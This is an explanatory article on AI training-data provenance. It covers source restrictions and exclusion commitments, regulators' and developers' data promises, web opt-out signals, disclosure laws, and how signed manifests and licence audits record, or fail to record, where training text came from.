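# Data provenance and training-data restrictions: what curated datasets guarantee about model behaviour

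## What is a restriction on training data, and what could it guarantee?

A restriction on training data is a rule about what material a developer may use to build an AI model. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text. During training, a program feeds the model passages of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to improve its predictions. Some developers now promise to use only text from licensed, institutional or public sources, and some promise to leave out what their customers write. Authors, customers and regulators have different reasons to want such promises.

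Any such promise requires provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from, who held rights in it, and what anyone did to it before training. The finished model can't replace that record, because nobody can inspect it and get a list of the books it was trained on. *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of the field by Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), points out that a model's weights do not link back to the data behind them.

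### Where data enter a model

The phrase "training data" suggests one pile of text. In practice there are several, and they arrive at different times.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, gives the model most of its knowledge. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge corpus. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes one corpus in unusual detail in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its report on a family of six models. Four of the models learned from the same 22 trillion tokens, which include web crawls, Wikipedia, legal texts, patents, medical papers and code.

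Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it on example requests paired with answers worth imitating. They also have the model write its own answers and reward the better ones. The reward may come from people who compare answers, another AI model that judges them, or a program that checks a sum or runs a piece of code. Ratings contain no text, but they still carry information into the weights. If raters consistently prefer short answers, the model will tend to give short answers. The model writes the rated answers during training, so no list of sources drawn up beforehand could contain them. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the pool of examples at this stage can change as the model writes more of them.

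Synthetic data, meaning training data that another model wrote, can enter at either stage. About 10 trillion of the tokens in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic. The team had two outside models write solutions, with their reasoning, to some 250 million mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B produced 800 billion tokens and GPT-OSS-120B produced 424 billion. Training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" is called distillation, and it makes the origins of the data harder to trace. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that if the teacher was accidentally trained on proprietary data, that data may pass to the student, whose developer may not know the teacher's sources.

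Data can also influence a model through the weights it is built from. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a sequence of phases, each with its own dataset and each starting from the weights the previous phase produced. (Midtraining comes between pretraining and posttraining, and uses more specialised data than pretraining.) A developer can therefore start with a model that somebody else trained, and the new model is then also a product of all that earlier training. Developers can merge weights too. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model, then combined them into one in a few minutes.

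Finally, a restriction on training data does not cover material that the model receives at run time, such as the user's question, uploaded files and web pages returned by a search tool. The model processes this material while it composes an answer, but its weights do not change. An assistant whose developers kept every medical record out of training will still read one that a patient uploads. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which developers must use to summarise their training data under the EU's AI Act, makes the same distinction. Developers need not report data that a model only uses in operation, unless the model "actively learns" from them. A footnote adds that the influence of such data on a model's outputs "may be significant".

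### Three kinds of restriction

A source restriction is a rule that allows only data from named kinds of source into a training dataset. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) followed one in *The Common Pile v0.1*, for which they assembled eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. They admitted only works in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose.

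An exclusion commitment, by contrast, rules out a class of training data and leaves the rest unrestricted. For example, an email provider might promise not to train on the messages in its customers' mailboxes.

A content filter removes documents because of what they contain, regardless of their source. The simplest filter is a word list. C4, a well-known web corpus, for example, excludes pages that contain any word on a list of bad words. More elaborate filters use classifiers, which are small models that score each document for properties such as toxicity or personal information. Some of these classifiers are trained to imitate a larger language model's judgements, so that model can influence which documents a corpus includes even if it wrote none of them. According to Xu and colleagues, the quality filter behind the web corpus FineWeb-Edu imitates a language model's ratings of educational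 value.

The three rules require different information, and each misses different problems. A source restriction requires the developer to know where a document came from, and it may admit anything the permitted source contains. A filter needs only the text, so it will pass a stolen document as readily as a licensed one. An exclusion commitment requires the developer to recognise the excluded class wherever it appears, which is easy for a mailbox on the company's own servers but hard for a private message that its recipient has pasted into a public forum. Developers often combine the rules. The K2 Team, for example, screened web pages by address and quality, and removed information that identifies people.

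### Input claims and behaviour claims

"We did not train this model on customers' emails" is an input claim, a statement about what went into the model. "This model will not reveal what is in customers' emails" is a behaviour claim, a statement about what the model will do. It is easy to mistake an input claim for a behaviour claim, and most of what can go wrong with a data promise comes from that mistake.

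*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) examines the gap most closely. It discusses unlearning, the attempt to make a model lose particular information. The most thorough method is to train a new model from scratch without the offending data, which leaves the developer in the same position as if that data had been excluded from the start. Data that never entered training cannot have affected the weights, and for some training methods researchers can prove related statements mathematically. But the model may still produce the excluded item. A model trained on many phone numbers may generate one that was not in its data. An image generator trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still draw something very like him, because the remaining data may include people dressed as him for Halloween.

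Let *D*₁ to *D*ₙ be the datasets used in successive training phases, including ratings and synthetic text, and let θ be the final weights. The weights depend on all the *D*s, and the answer to a prompt *x* depends on θ and *x*. An input claim about an item is a claim that it is missing from the *D*s. The claim is only as strong as its coverage. It has to hold for every *D*, and nothing else in the *D*s may derive from the item through a teacher model or a filter. Even if these conditions are met, the claim does not establish what the model has inferred from the other data or limit what *x* can contain. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a person whose records a developer has removed. If a user supplies that person's address and demographic details, the model can combine them with what it has learned about many similar people to infer the person's state of health.

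A behaviour claim may also hold, more or less, when the input claim is false. For example, a developer can train a model on a text, let the model memorise it, and add a filter that blocks the text from the outputs.

### What each hope would require

People look to data restrictions for four things: lawful use, privacy, the absence of dangerous abilities, and good conduct.

Lawful use is the closest to a claim about inputs, since one legal question is whether the developer had the right to copy the text. The licences settle that question only if they are genuine, and often they are not. Kandpal and colleagues describe "license laundering", in which someone who does not own a work redistributes it under a licence the owner never gave. They also point out that an open licence on a collection need not cover the documents inside it. Permission must extend to synthetic data too, and it is not settled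 whether a developer may put an open licence on text from a model trained on unlicensed works. Even if the whole corpus is properly licensed, the model's outputs can raise a separate legal question. Under US copyright law, a court may ask whether an output is "substantially similar" to a protected work, and the Spiderman case shows how a model could produce such an output without having trained on a copy of the work.

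A restriction on training data could guarantee privacy only if the private information were also missing from the permitted sources. Excluding private messages, for example, would not remove a court judgment that names the same person. The information would also have to be impossible to infer from data about other people, even with help from the prompt.

It is harder to guarantee that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer can remove a particular paper on designing viruses from a corpus because it is a discrete document. Knowledge of how to make a toxic molecule is spread over thousands of harmless documents, and Bogen and colleagues argue that removal cannot target it. The model may still piece the knowledge together if too little is removed, but removing all the chemistry would leave it with no knowledge of chemistry. The input claim supports the behaviour claim only if the remaining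 data is insufficient for the ability and nobody supplies the missing part later through search or further training.

Good conduct is the hardest property for a restriction on training data to guarantee. The kind of source would have to be reliably linked to the kind of behaviour, and the link would have to survive post-training, which is meant to change behaviour. It is hard to see why origin alone would supply such a link. For example, we may know that a book came from a library, but libraries keep swindlers' memoirs as well as treatises on ethics.

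### One promise, followed through the pipeline

Suppose a company announces a chatbot "trained only on library books and government records". People have built similar systems, and their work shows what the company would have to decide at each stage.

The promise does apply to the sources themselves. The obvious source of books is Harvard Library's collection of 983,004 scanned volumes, which contains about 242 billion tokens in some 250 languages (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026, *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*). For government records, the company could use the sources listed in *The Common Pile*, which include federal regulations, patents back to 1782, British parliamentary debates and court decisions. But the promise is loosely worded, because "library books" doesn't specify copyright status. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), the paper that introduced the Harvard collection,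 reports that the scans cover 1,075,899 volumes and that the published set contains only those with no known copyright. Under the promise, the company could also train on the other 93,000 or so. Government publications also sometimes quote books that are still in copyright.

The promise does not cover how scans are cleaned. The Harvard team wanted to separate the main text of each book from title pages, indexes and bibliographies, so it trained a page classifier on 44,532 examples written by GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. None of that text went into the books, but it influenced which pages count as main text, and a developer may well train on the main text alone. The European Commission does not ask about this either, since its section on synthetic data leaves out the use of AI to clean or enrich a dataset.

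The Harvard books are about one-ninetieth the size of the corpus used to train the K2 models. A company that runs short of text can have another model rewrite the books as lessons or solve the exercises in old textbooks. The promise doesn't specify whether a Victorian algebra exercise with a solution by Qwen3 counts as a library book, and a company under pressure might choose the interpretation that suits it.

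The promise also doesn't rule out starting with somebody else's model. The company could take a model trained on web pages and train it further on nothing but library books. "Trained only on" would then be true of the company's own training but false of the model it sells. This reading is plausible, because when a firm modifies an existing model and becomes responsible for the result, the European Commission has it report only the data it added. But the firm must also name the model it began with, and the invented promise includes no such disclosure.

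A restriction on training data is hardest to keep in post-training, because libraries hold no conversations between users and chatbots. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *A Language Model from 1913*, which describes TypewriterLM, a model meant to know nothing after 1913. Its corpus comes about as close to meeting that restriction as anyone has managed: 97.7% of it is the Harvard collection, and the rest includes parliamentary debates and proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. They also built their own tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, to avoid bringing in modern vocabulary. Example answers written by living people or current models would have introduced modern material, so they took the answers from old documents. A program rejected any answer containing words that were not in its source passage, apart from a short list of function words such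 as "the" and "thou". However, Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, wrote the instructions that go with the first thousand answers, and a language model ranked the candidates.

Ratings are another gap, because a restriction on documents doesn't cover preferences. The example answers for talkie-1930, a model of English text from before 1931, came from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias. According to talkie-lm's model page, its developers then tuned it further with a language model as judge. Both teams tried hard to exclude modern influence and disclosed where they had allowed it. A company that doesn't describe its post-training has probably used modern models more freely than they did.

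A model's training data can keep growing after release. Developers often continue to collect feedback from users and fine-tune on it, as Bengio and colleagues describe, so a promise about what a model was trained on covers only the version that existed when the promise was made. Later versions could be trained on users' chats with that one. And if the company connects its chatbot to a search engine, a model that has never trained on a newspaper can use this morning's news to answer a question about last night's election.

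## What have developers promised, and what do the promises leave out?

Developers seldom promise anything as sweeping as "trained only on library books". Most promises exclude one class of data and don't restrict the rest. The small print may also limit a promise about "private messages" or "your content" to one product, continent or kind of customer.

### Private messages and AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts for its user, for example by reading and answering email. To do this it needs access to the mailbox, which may let the company that runs the agent see messages it could not otherwise see. Several companies planned to train models on such messages but have now dropped the plan, according to *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December by the Data Protection Commission, Ireland's privacy regulator. This matters well beyond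 Ireland because many large technology companies have their European base there, so the Irish regulator takes the lead in supervising them under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

The excluded data are private communications, such as emails and direct messages, that a company extracts through an agent or a similar tool. The regulator did not name the companies or publish their commitments, so people cannot tell whether the promise applies to the agent they use. The regulator reports only that "AI training on private communications will not now happen". An ordinary reader would take that to cover every stage of training, but it is less clear whether it covers ratings or synthetic emails based on real ones.

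Another gap is geographic. The regulator's authority comes from the GDPR, which applies in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), so a company could keep its promise there and still train on messages sent in Ohio. The statement also gives no end date and lists no exceptions.

The commitment does have some legal weight behind it. In the regulator's view, training on private communications breaks the GDPR, so a company that changed its mind would risk enforcement. The Data Protection Commission promises to "work to ensure that these commitments are upheld" and to take further action where necessary. It has not explained how it will find out what the companies do with the messages. (Whether an outsider can check this by technical means is a separate problem.)

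The statement is unusually direct about non-users. When someone connects an agent to their mailbox, the agent can read every message from friends, patients or employees, who probably don't know it exists. The commitment keeps those messages out of training, but the agent may still read them at run time. The regulator also reminds people of their right to opt out of training, but this is little help to non-users, who have no account and so no setting to change.

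X, the social network, had already trained models on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about third parties, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relays a Politico story of November 2026. X suspended the practice when the Irish regulator asked it to. A suspension is weaker than a promise to stop using the data, and it doesn't change models already trained on it.

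The commitments are weaker still for "special category" data, the GDPR's term for especially sensitive information such as health records, religious beliefs and trade union membership. The Data Protection Commission has secured promises from "several companies" not to use such data and is still negotiating. Its general rule is that companies may not train on this data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", which leaves unclear what full compliance would require.

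The GDPR bans the processing of special category data unless one of a list of conditions applies, and Jameson explains in *Mind the gap* that none of them fits model training neatly. Yet a developer who scrapes the web will almost inevitably collect some of this data. In draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, suggests that the ban may not apply to incidental collection in some cases. The processing must resemble what a search engine does, and the collection must be unintentional. The developer must also have had real difficulty knowing in advance what it would collect, and must take measures against spreading the data. A company whose agent connects to a health app would struggle to meet these conditions, because it knows what kind of data the app holds.

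A regulator can disclose much more when it names the company, as an earlier case shows. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) reports that LinkedIn planned to train its own generative models on its European members' personal data from November 2025. After the regulator objected, LinkedIn reduced the kinds of data and the period they came from, improved its measures to keep out users under 18, and added filters for sensitive material, such as trade union content, on certain pages and groups. Members could opt out with a switch or a form, and LinkedIn had to report within five months of starting on how well the safeguards worked. The regulator "has not approved, or found compliant" the training, but saw no need to intervene further at that point. LinkedIn still uses members' data by default, so the safeguards limit that use rather than prevent it.

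### Ten developers and the UK regulator

In October 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) obtained commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. According to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), the developers will give people clearer information, make it easier for them to exercise their rights, and assess safeguards more rigorously. None of the listed changes excludes any kind of data, so a company could make all of them and still train on exactly the same text as before.

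The promises still respond to a real complaint. *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (Almond, 2024) reported that the ICO had found "a serious lack of transparency" about training data. The regulator now expects developers to identify a lawful basis for using personal data, be open about that use, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk, according to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026). The ICO has sometimes gone further. *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (ICO, January 2026), a summary of its work with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, lists among the results a halt to data processing until organisations could meet their legal obligations.

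The October announcement says that the ten developers have "made, or committed to make" the changes, which doesn't distinguish finished work from intentions. The ICO is monitoring progress. It originally picked 11 companies and, according to Stan (2026) in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, chose them based on the risk of breaking the rules, share of the UK market, and use of higher-risk training data. The eleventh, xAI, is not among those that made commitments, because the ICO paused that part of the work when it opened a formal investigation into xAI's chatbot, Grok.

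The ICO also concedes that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with UK data protection law, and it has raised the problem with the government. One example is the right to erasure, because it is hard to make a model unlearn one person's data.

### What the terms of service allow

Most people's only agreement with an AI company is its terms of service, which usually treat consumers and businesses differently. In late 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all told business customers that they would not train their general models on those customers' data without permission. But OpenAI could train on consumers' ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user turned this off in the settings. Google had much the same policy for Gemini, as did Microsoft for Copilot in many countries. An office worker's question could therefore be excluded from training by default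 at work but not at home, even in what looked like the same product.

Meta trained on adults' public posts and their conversations with its assistant, and it offered an objection form in the EU. It excluded private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shared them with the assistant. One member of a group chat could therefore waive the exclusion for everyone else, which again raises the problem of non-users.

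Opting out had limits too, and the easiest to overlook involved the feedback buttons. If a ChatGPT user had turned training off but then clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, OpenAI could use the whole conversation for training. Google and Anthropic also made exceptions for feedback. Anthropic could also use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content and for safety research, even if the user had opted out. Flagged conversations probably include some of the most personal ones, so this exception matters more than its size suggests.

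Some terms protect the user's identity but still allow the company to keep the text. Microsoft promised to remove details such as names, phone numbers and addresses before training. When Google's human reviewers had read a chat, Google separated it from the user's account and kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted the original. Removing a name does not always hide a person's identity, since a message about the only vet on a small island still identifies the vet.

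Apple made the broadest promise of the six. It said it did not train its foundation models on users' private personal data or their interactions. But people's email could influence its training data indirectly, through a method Apple described in April 2025. The company generates a large set of synthetic emails and sends representations of them to the devices of users who have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a sample of the user's recent mail and reports which synthetic message is closest. Apple adds random noise to the reports under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the result, and uses the totals to choose better synthetic emails. No real email leaves the device, and Apple's promise remains true as worded, but users' mail still helps make the synthetic text more realistic.

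All six companies can change these terms, and Anthropic did so in 2025. Until then it had not trained on consumers' chats with Claude by default, apart from the exceptions for feedback and safety. On 28 August 2025 it announced that it would start training on new and resumed chats from free and paid individual accounts if users allowed it. Existing users had about a month to choose, and Anthropic later extended the deadline to 8 October. The pop-up asking for their choice had the training switch already set to "on". For users who agreed, Anthropic would keep chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Chats from business, government and education customers remained excluded from training.

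Anthropic gave notice and offered a choice, so this was not a broken promise. But someone who had picked Claude in 2024 because it didn't train on chats could have lost that protection with one click, perhaps without reading the notice. Users could opt out later, but this would affect only future training and would not change a model already trained on their chats.

### "Publicly available" and "public domain"

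Companies often describe the rest of their training data as "publicly available", a term easily confused with "public domain". A work is in the public domain if copyright does not protect it, for instance because the term has expired, so anyone may copy it. A work is publicly available if people can access it. Most of today's news articles, holiday photographs and forum posts are publicly available, and copyright protects nearly all of them.

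OpenAI has defined its own usage as information that is "freely and openly available on the internet", which excludes pages behind passwords or paywalls. The Benton Institute's *For AI firms, anything "public" is fair game* quotes this definition. It also cites Ed Newton-Rex, a developer who resigned from Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, who thinks the phrase is "probably designed to confuse people". The definition concerns access, not permission, so read literally it would include a pirated novel posted on an open website.

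Neither term offers much privacy protection. A developer who used only public-domain text would have a strong answer to a novelist's copyright complaint, but a much weaker one to a privacy complaint from a person named in a court judgment.

### A single opt-out for websites

Website owners have had one way to object to the use of their publicly available pages, a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers (the programs that fetch web pages) which parts of a site to avoid. Until now they have had to write separate rules for each AI company. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a shared signal. A site owner addresses a rule to "__usage_ai-training" instead of to a particular crawler, and every participating company is supposed to follow it. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reproduces an example from the proposal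 in which the owner refuses training on the whole site except for a folder of press material.

No company was honouring the signal when the four made their announcements. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google plans to follow early that year. Anthropic has begun building support but has given no launch date. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the step as a "voluntary effort" that the company aims to complete "in the coming months". The technical proposal, by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body that has not approved it. An IETF working group had been developing a different method, which adds a new kind of "content-usage" rule to the file and is set out in *AI Preference Attachment* (2025).

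The companies also differ on what the signal means. At Google, it will block both training and grounding, which is Gemini's use of a site's pages at run time to support its answers. Microsoft lets owners set separate preferences for grounding and training, but it is retiring an older opt-out based on the NoArchive and NoCache tags. Owners who relied on those tags will lose their protection unless they switch. Rijo gives the date as 1 March 2027, while *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) puts it a month earlier.

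Publishers' representatives are unimpressed. Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishing standards coalition, objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless the owner refuses. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive calls the signal "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying text from outside scrapers or using public archives of web pages such as Common Crawl. Abu-Fadel adds that Meta has not committed to the signal.

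The signal also has a more serious flaw, which is that it applies to a web address rather than to a work. If a newspaper refuses training and a reader pastes one of its articles into a forum that allows it, a crawler can collect the article from the forum without violating either site's signal. Neither the journalist nor the people named in the article have a say in what either site allows.

Abu-Fadel cites ScalePost, a firm that tracked more than 50 publishers' sites and found that only 0.15% of about a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers in 30 days were for robots.txt. The share can be this low even if crawlers check the file regularly, because a crawler can read it once and then fetch thousands of pages. The crawlers evidently read the file often, since 0.15% of a billion is 1.5 million requests, or roughly 1,000 a day for each of 50 sites, but the figure does not measure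 whether they obey it.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, using the European Commission's template. This rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rule with fines since August 2026.

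The template requires more disclosure than most companies' voluntary statements provide. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains they scraped most heavily, generally the top 10% by volume of content. They must also disclose whether they trained on users' interactions with the model or on data from their other services, so readers can compare the summary with the terms of service. But they need only give data sizes in broad bands, and the top band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". The Commission can check whether a summary is complete, but it does not check the data work by work for copyright violations.

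California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must describe the sources or owners, give at least a rough number of data points, and state whether the data include copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data. The statute has no penalty of its own. xAI sued to block it a few days before it took effect, arguing among other things that it would expose trade secrets.

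A novelist could read both kinds of summary and still not know whether a developer had used her book. Another Californian bill, AB 412, is meant to fix this by making developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Supporters argue that the developer chose the data, and that without disclosure an author may have no grounds for demanding payment or suing. They also see the bill as a way to give creative workers some leverage against very large companies.

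Opponents reply that nobody could compile the list. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued this in June 2026, when the bill was before the California Senate, in an article that Techdirt republished. Developers would have to record every registered work they use, but the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works to check against. Some owners can register a work without depositing a copy that the public can see, as software companies do with secret code. A poem on a message board may not show who wrote it or whether it is registered. Mullin adds that the largest companies could hire compliance teams while small developers gave up, and that copyright owners already have no trouble suing.

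The practical objection is strong for text scraped from the open web but much weaker for books and licensed archives, which come with titles and authors. A developer could list those without solving the whole problem. Mullin's point about lawsuits is less convincing, because before suing, an owner needs some reason to think that a developer used her work. A narrower law could require a developer to search its corpus for text that an author supplies. This would work without a complete register of copyrighted works, but the developer would need to have kept its corpus in a searchable form.

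## How is the origin of training data recorded, and where do the records fail?

A developer that has kept its corpus can search it for a novelist's text. To show that it had the right to use that text, the developer also has to know where its copy came from. It needs to record the source when it collects the copy, because the web page may later change or disappear, and other people may repost the text without credit.

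### What a usable record holds

The most useful kind of record describes a single document. For example, the record for a chapter of an open biology textbook would give the web address, download date, rights holder and licence, and say where the rights holder stated that licence. It would also list what the developer did to the file, such as extracting the text and replacing email addresses with placeholders. Finally, it would include a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. The same contents always give the same hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash.

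The date a text was collected matters because owners sometimes change their licences. Kandpal and colleagues gathered the Common Pile in late 2024 and warn that some of its licence information may be out of date. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so a developer with dated records could at least show that it took a text while the open licence was in force.

Few corpora come with as much detail as *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025), which attaches a standard licence code to each of its 35.78 million German documents. Common Corpus, another large open collection, doesn't keep full licence information for every document. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) documents the training data of its model, Soofi S, by dataset. It gives each dataset's name, size and number of repeats, and lists datasets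 that were considered but left out. It publishes only aggregate statistics for commercially licensed sources. Readers can work out the proportions of the mixture from this documentation but can't look up a particular article.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes the main standard forms for recording the origin of training data. A datasheet describes what a dataset contains, how its makers collected it and what they meant it for. SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a "bill of materials", a machine-readable list of components and their licences. Software companies already use such lists, and both formats now have versions for AI.

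### Keeping the record attached to the text

Developers remove duplicates before training because repeated text makes models worse and encourages memorisation. In the Common Pile, two documents count as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their runs of 20 consecutive words. Web datasets can overlap heavily. To build a small Tamil model from scratch, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026, *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*) began with 87.7 million Tamil documents and had 61.3 million left after removing near-duplicates. In one web dataset, CulturaX, 44% of the characters were in groups of near-duplicates that also included documents from another dataset, OSCAR.

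A document can have several recorded origins, and it is risky for a developer who keeps only one copy to discard the records of the others. Suppose a newspaper reserves all rights in a story and a blogger reposts it under an open licence. The conflict between the two records is good evidence that the blogger had no right to grant the licence. A developer who keeps only the blog's copy and its record loses that evidence.

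The list of documents also has to record how often the model trained on each one. Agaram's corpus contains 39.4 billion tokens, but the model trained on 50 billion because the team repeated the best Tamil sources up to four times. Soofi S's developers, by contrast, assembled about 23 trillion tokens for the first phase of training but used 20 trillion, so the model never trained on part of the documented corpus. To reconstruct what a model trained on, an auditor would need the sampling rules and the random seed as well as the list.

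*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a record of the training run itself, including the names and hashes of the datasets, the sampling policy, the code version, a hash of the random seeds, and the hash of the finished model file. The developer signs the record, and the model's hash ties it to that file, so nobody can pass it off as the record of a different model.

### What a signature shows

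A manifest is a list of files with their hashes. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes how to build and sign one for a set of labelled sound recordings. For each recording *i*, a program computes

ℓᵢ = SHA-256(idᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ hᵢ(audio) ‖ hᵢ(features)),

where id is the recording's identifier, y is its label, the two h terms are hashes of its files, and ‖ means joining the items end to end. The program then hashes these results in pairs, hashes the new results in pairs, and so on until only one hash remains, called the root. The structure is known as a Merkle tree. If anyone alters a single label, its ℓ changes, and so does every hash above it, including the root. The developer signs the root, and the training program recomputes it before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match. Checking that one recording is in the set takes only about log₂ *N* hashes, or roughly 30 for a set of a billion.

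Someone who downloads a signed dataset can check it by computing the hash of their copy and verifying the signature, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the data haven't changed since the holder of the signing key approved them. The check is weaker without a signature. *Caleta* (2026), a paper on software for running models locally, points out that the check's security then depends on where the expected hash came from. An attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash published next to it.

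A valid signature does not make a provenance record true. Someone could sign a collection of pirated novels labelled "MIT licence", and every hash would match. The signature also can't reveal a dataset that the developer left out of the record. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) describes a similar weakness in tools that reuse earlier results when their inputs haven't changed. These tools work only if they have a complete list of inputs, and the list is often wrong. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) develops a cryptographic method for proving that a model was fine-tuned on a particular dataset, but concedes that such verification is "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

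Records of processing have a related weakness, since they can show that a step ran without showing that it worked. The Agaram team had an AI coding agent read documents in the finished corpus instead of the logs. Each of the four times it did this, the agent found faults that the automatic checks had missed, including Python code that had lost its indentation.

### Licences from people who had no right to give them

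The best-known case of licence laundering is Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library called Bibliotik. It circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, although the books' authors and publishers had granted no rights. A Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Bloomberg all trained models on it. Authors sued Anthropic, and a US federal judge ruled that fair use covered the training but not the company's acquisition and storage of pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. The company was liable because of where the copies came from, so a proper record could have warned it.

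Kandpal and colleagues tried to keep laundered text out of the Common Pile by accepting only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had granted the licence. They excluded OpenAlex, an index of scholarly papers, because its licence information is unreliable. They also excluded YouTube-Commons, a collection of video transcripts. They then transcribed 1.1 million videos from more than 2,000 hand-picked YouTube channels that publish original, openly licensed speech.

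The German Commons uses the same definition of an open licence as the Common Pile but includes both sources that the Common Pile rejected. One of them, YouTube-Commons, supplies 14.48 billion of its 154.56 billion tokens, or about 9%. Gienapp and colleagues acknowledge that they trust the licences their providers give, without an independent audit, and that some will be wrong. They reduce the risk by relying mostly on libraries, universities and government agencies, and they argue that open German text is too scarce for a stricter rule. That trade-off is reasonable for old newspapers from a national library but harder to defend for YouTube, where anyone can upload someone else's lecture and mark it as openly licensed.

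### Open collections with closed documents inside

Even a licence given in good faith may cover less than it seems to. The web corpora Dolma, FineWeb and TxT360 use the ODC-By licence, whose terms cover the collection as a database but not the individual documents. The people who wrote the web pages still hold the copyright in their text.

Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, measured the gap in one medical dataset. Evidence Inference 2.0 contains reports of clinical trials, with questions and answers about their results. The questions and answers are under the MIT licence, and the reports come from the "open-access subset" of PubMed Central, a US government archive. Li's script read the licence statement of every report. Only 1,431 of the 2,657 reports in the training set were in the public domain or under a licence that asks for no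 more than credit. The other 46% had more restrictive terms or stated no licence. (Some of these were under share-alike licences, which require adaptations to carry the same licence. The Common Pile accepts those but Li did not.)

The mismatch can also occur within a single document. To find openly licensed web pages, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for Creative Commons notices. Such a notice often applies only to a photograph on the page, while the surrounding article is under ordinary copyright. The team checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. This works for sites with a consistent policy, but it can't catch every passage their writers copied from elsewhere. The Common Pile also includes comments from GitHub, where software developers share code. Under GitHub's terms, a comment takes the licence of the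 project it belongs to, but a user may have pasted in a page from a commercial manual that neither the user nor the project had the right to license.

### How common the errors are

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, published the first large audit of dataset licences in 2023. Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. Omissions still seem common. A 2025 study by Stalnaker and colleagues found no recognisable licence tag on 74.7% of datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. The two audits covered different datasets, so their figures don't show a trend.

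Two audits from 2026 followed licences further. The first, *Permissive-Washing*, examined datasets labelled with permissive licences such as MIT and Apache, which allow almost any use but require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and a copyright notice. Only 3.5% of the 1,015 datasets came with the full licence text, and 2.3% had both the text and the notice. Jewitt and colleagues conclude that many users can't safely rely on the label. Missing text or notices are probably a less serious defect than a false licence, because an owner who selects "MIT" from a menu presumably means to allow reuse. But without a copyright notice, it is harder for later users to find out who the owner was.

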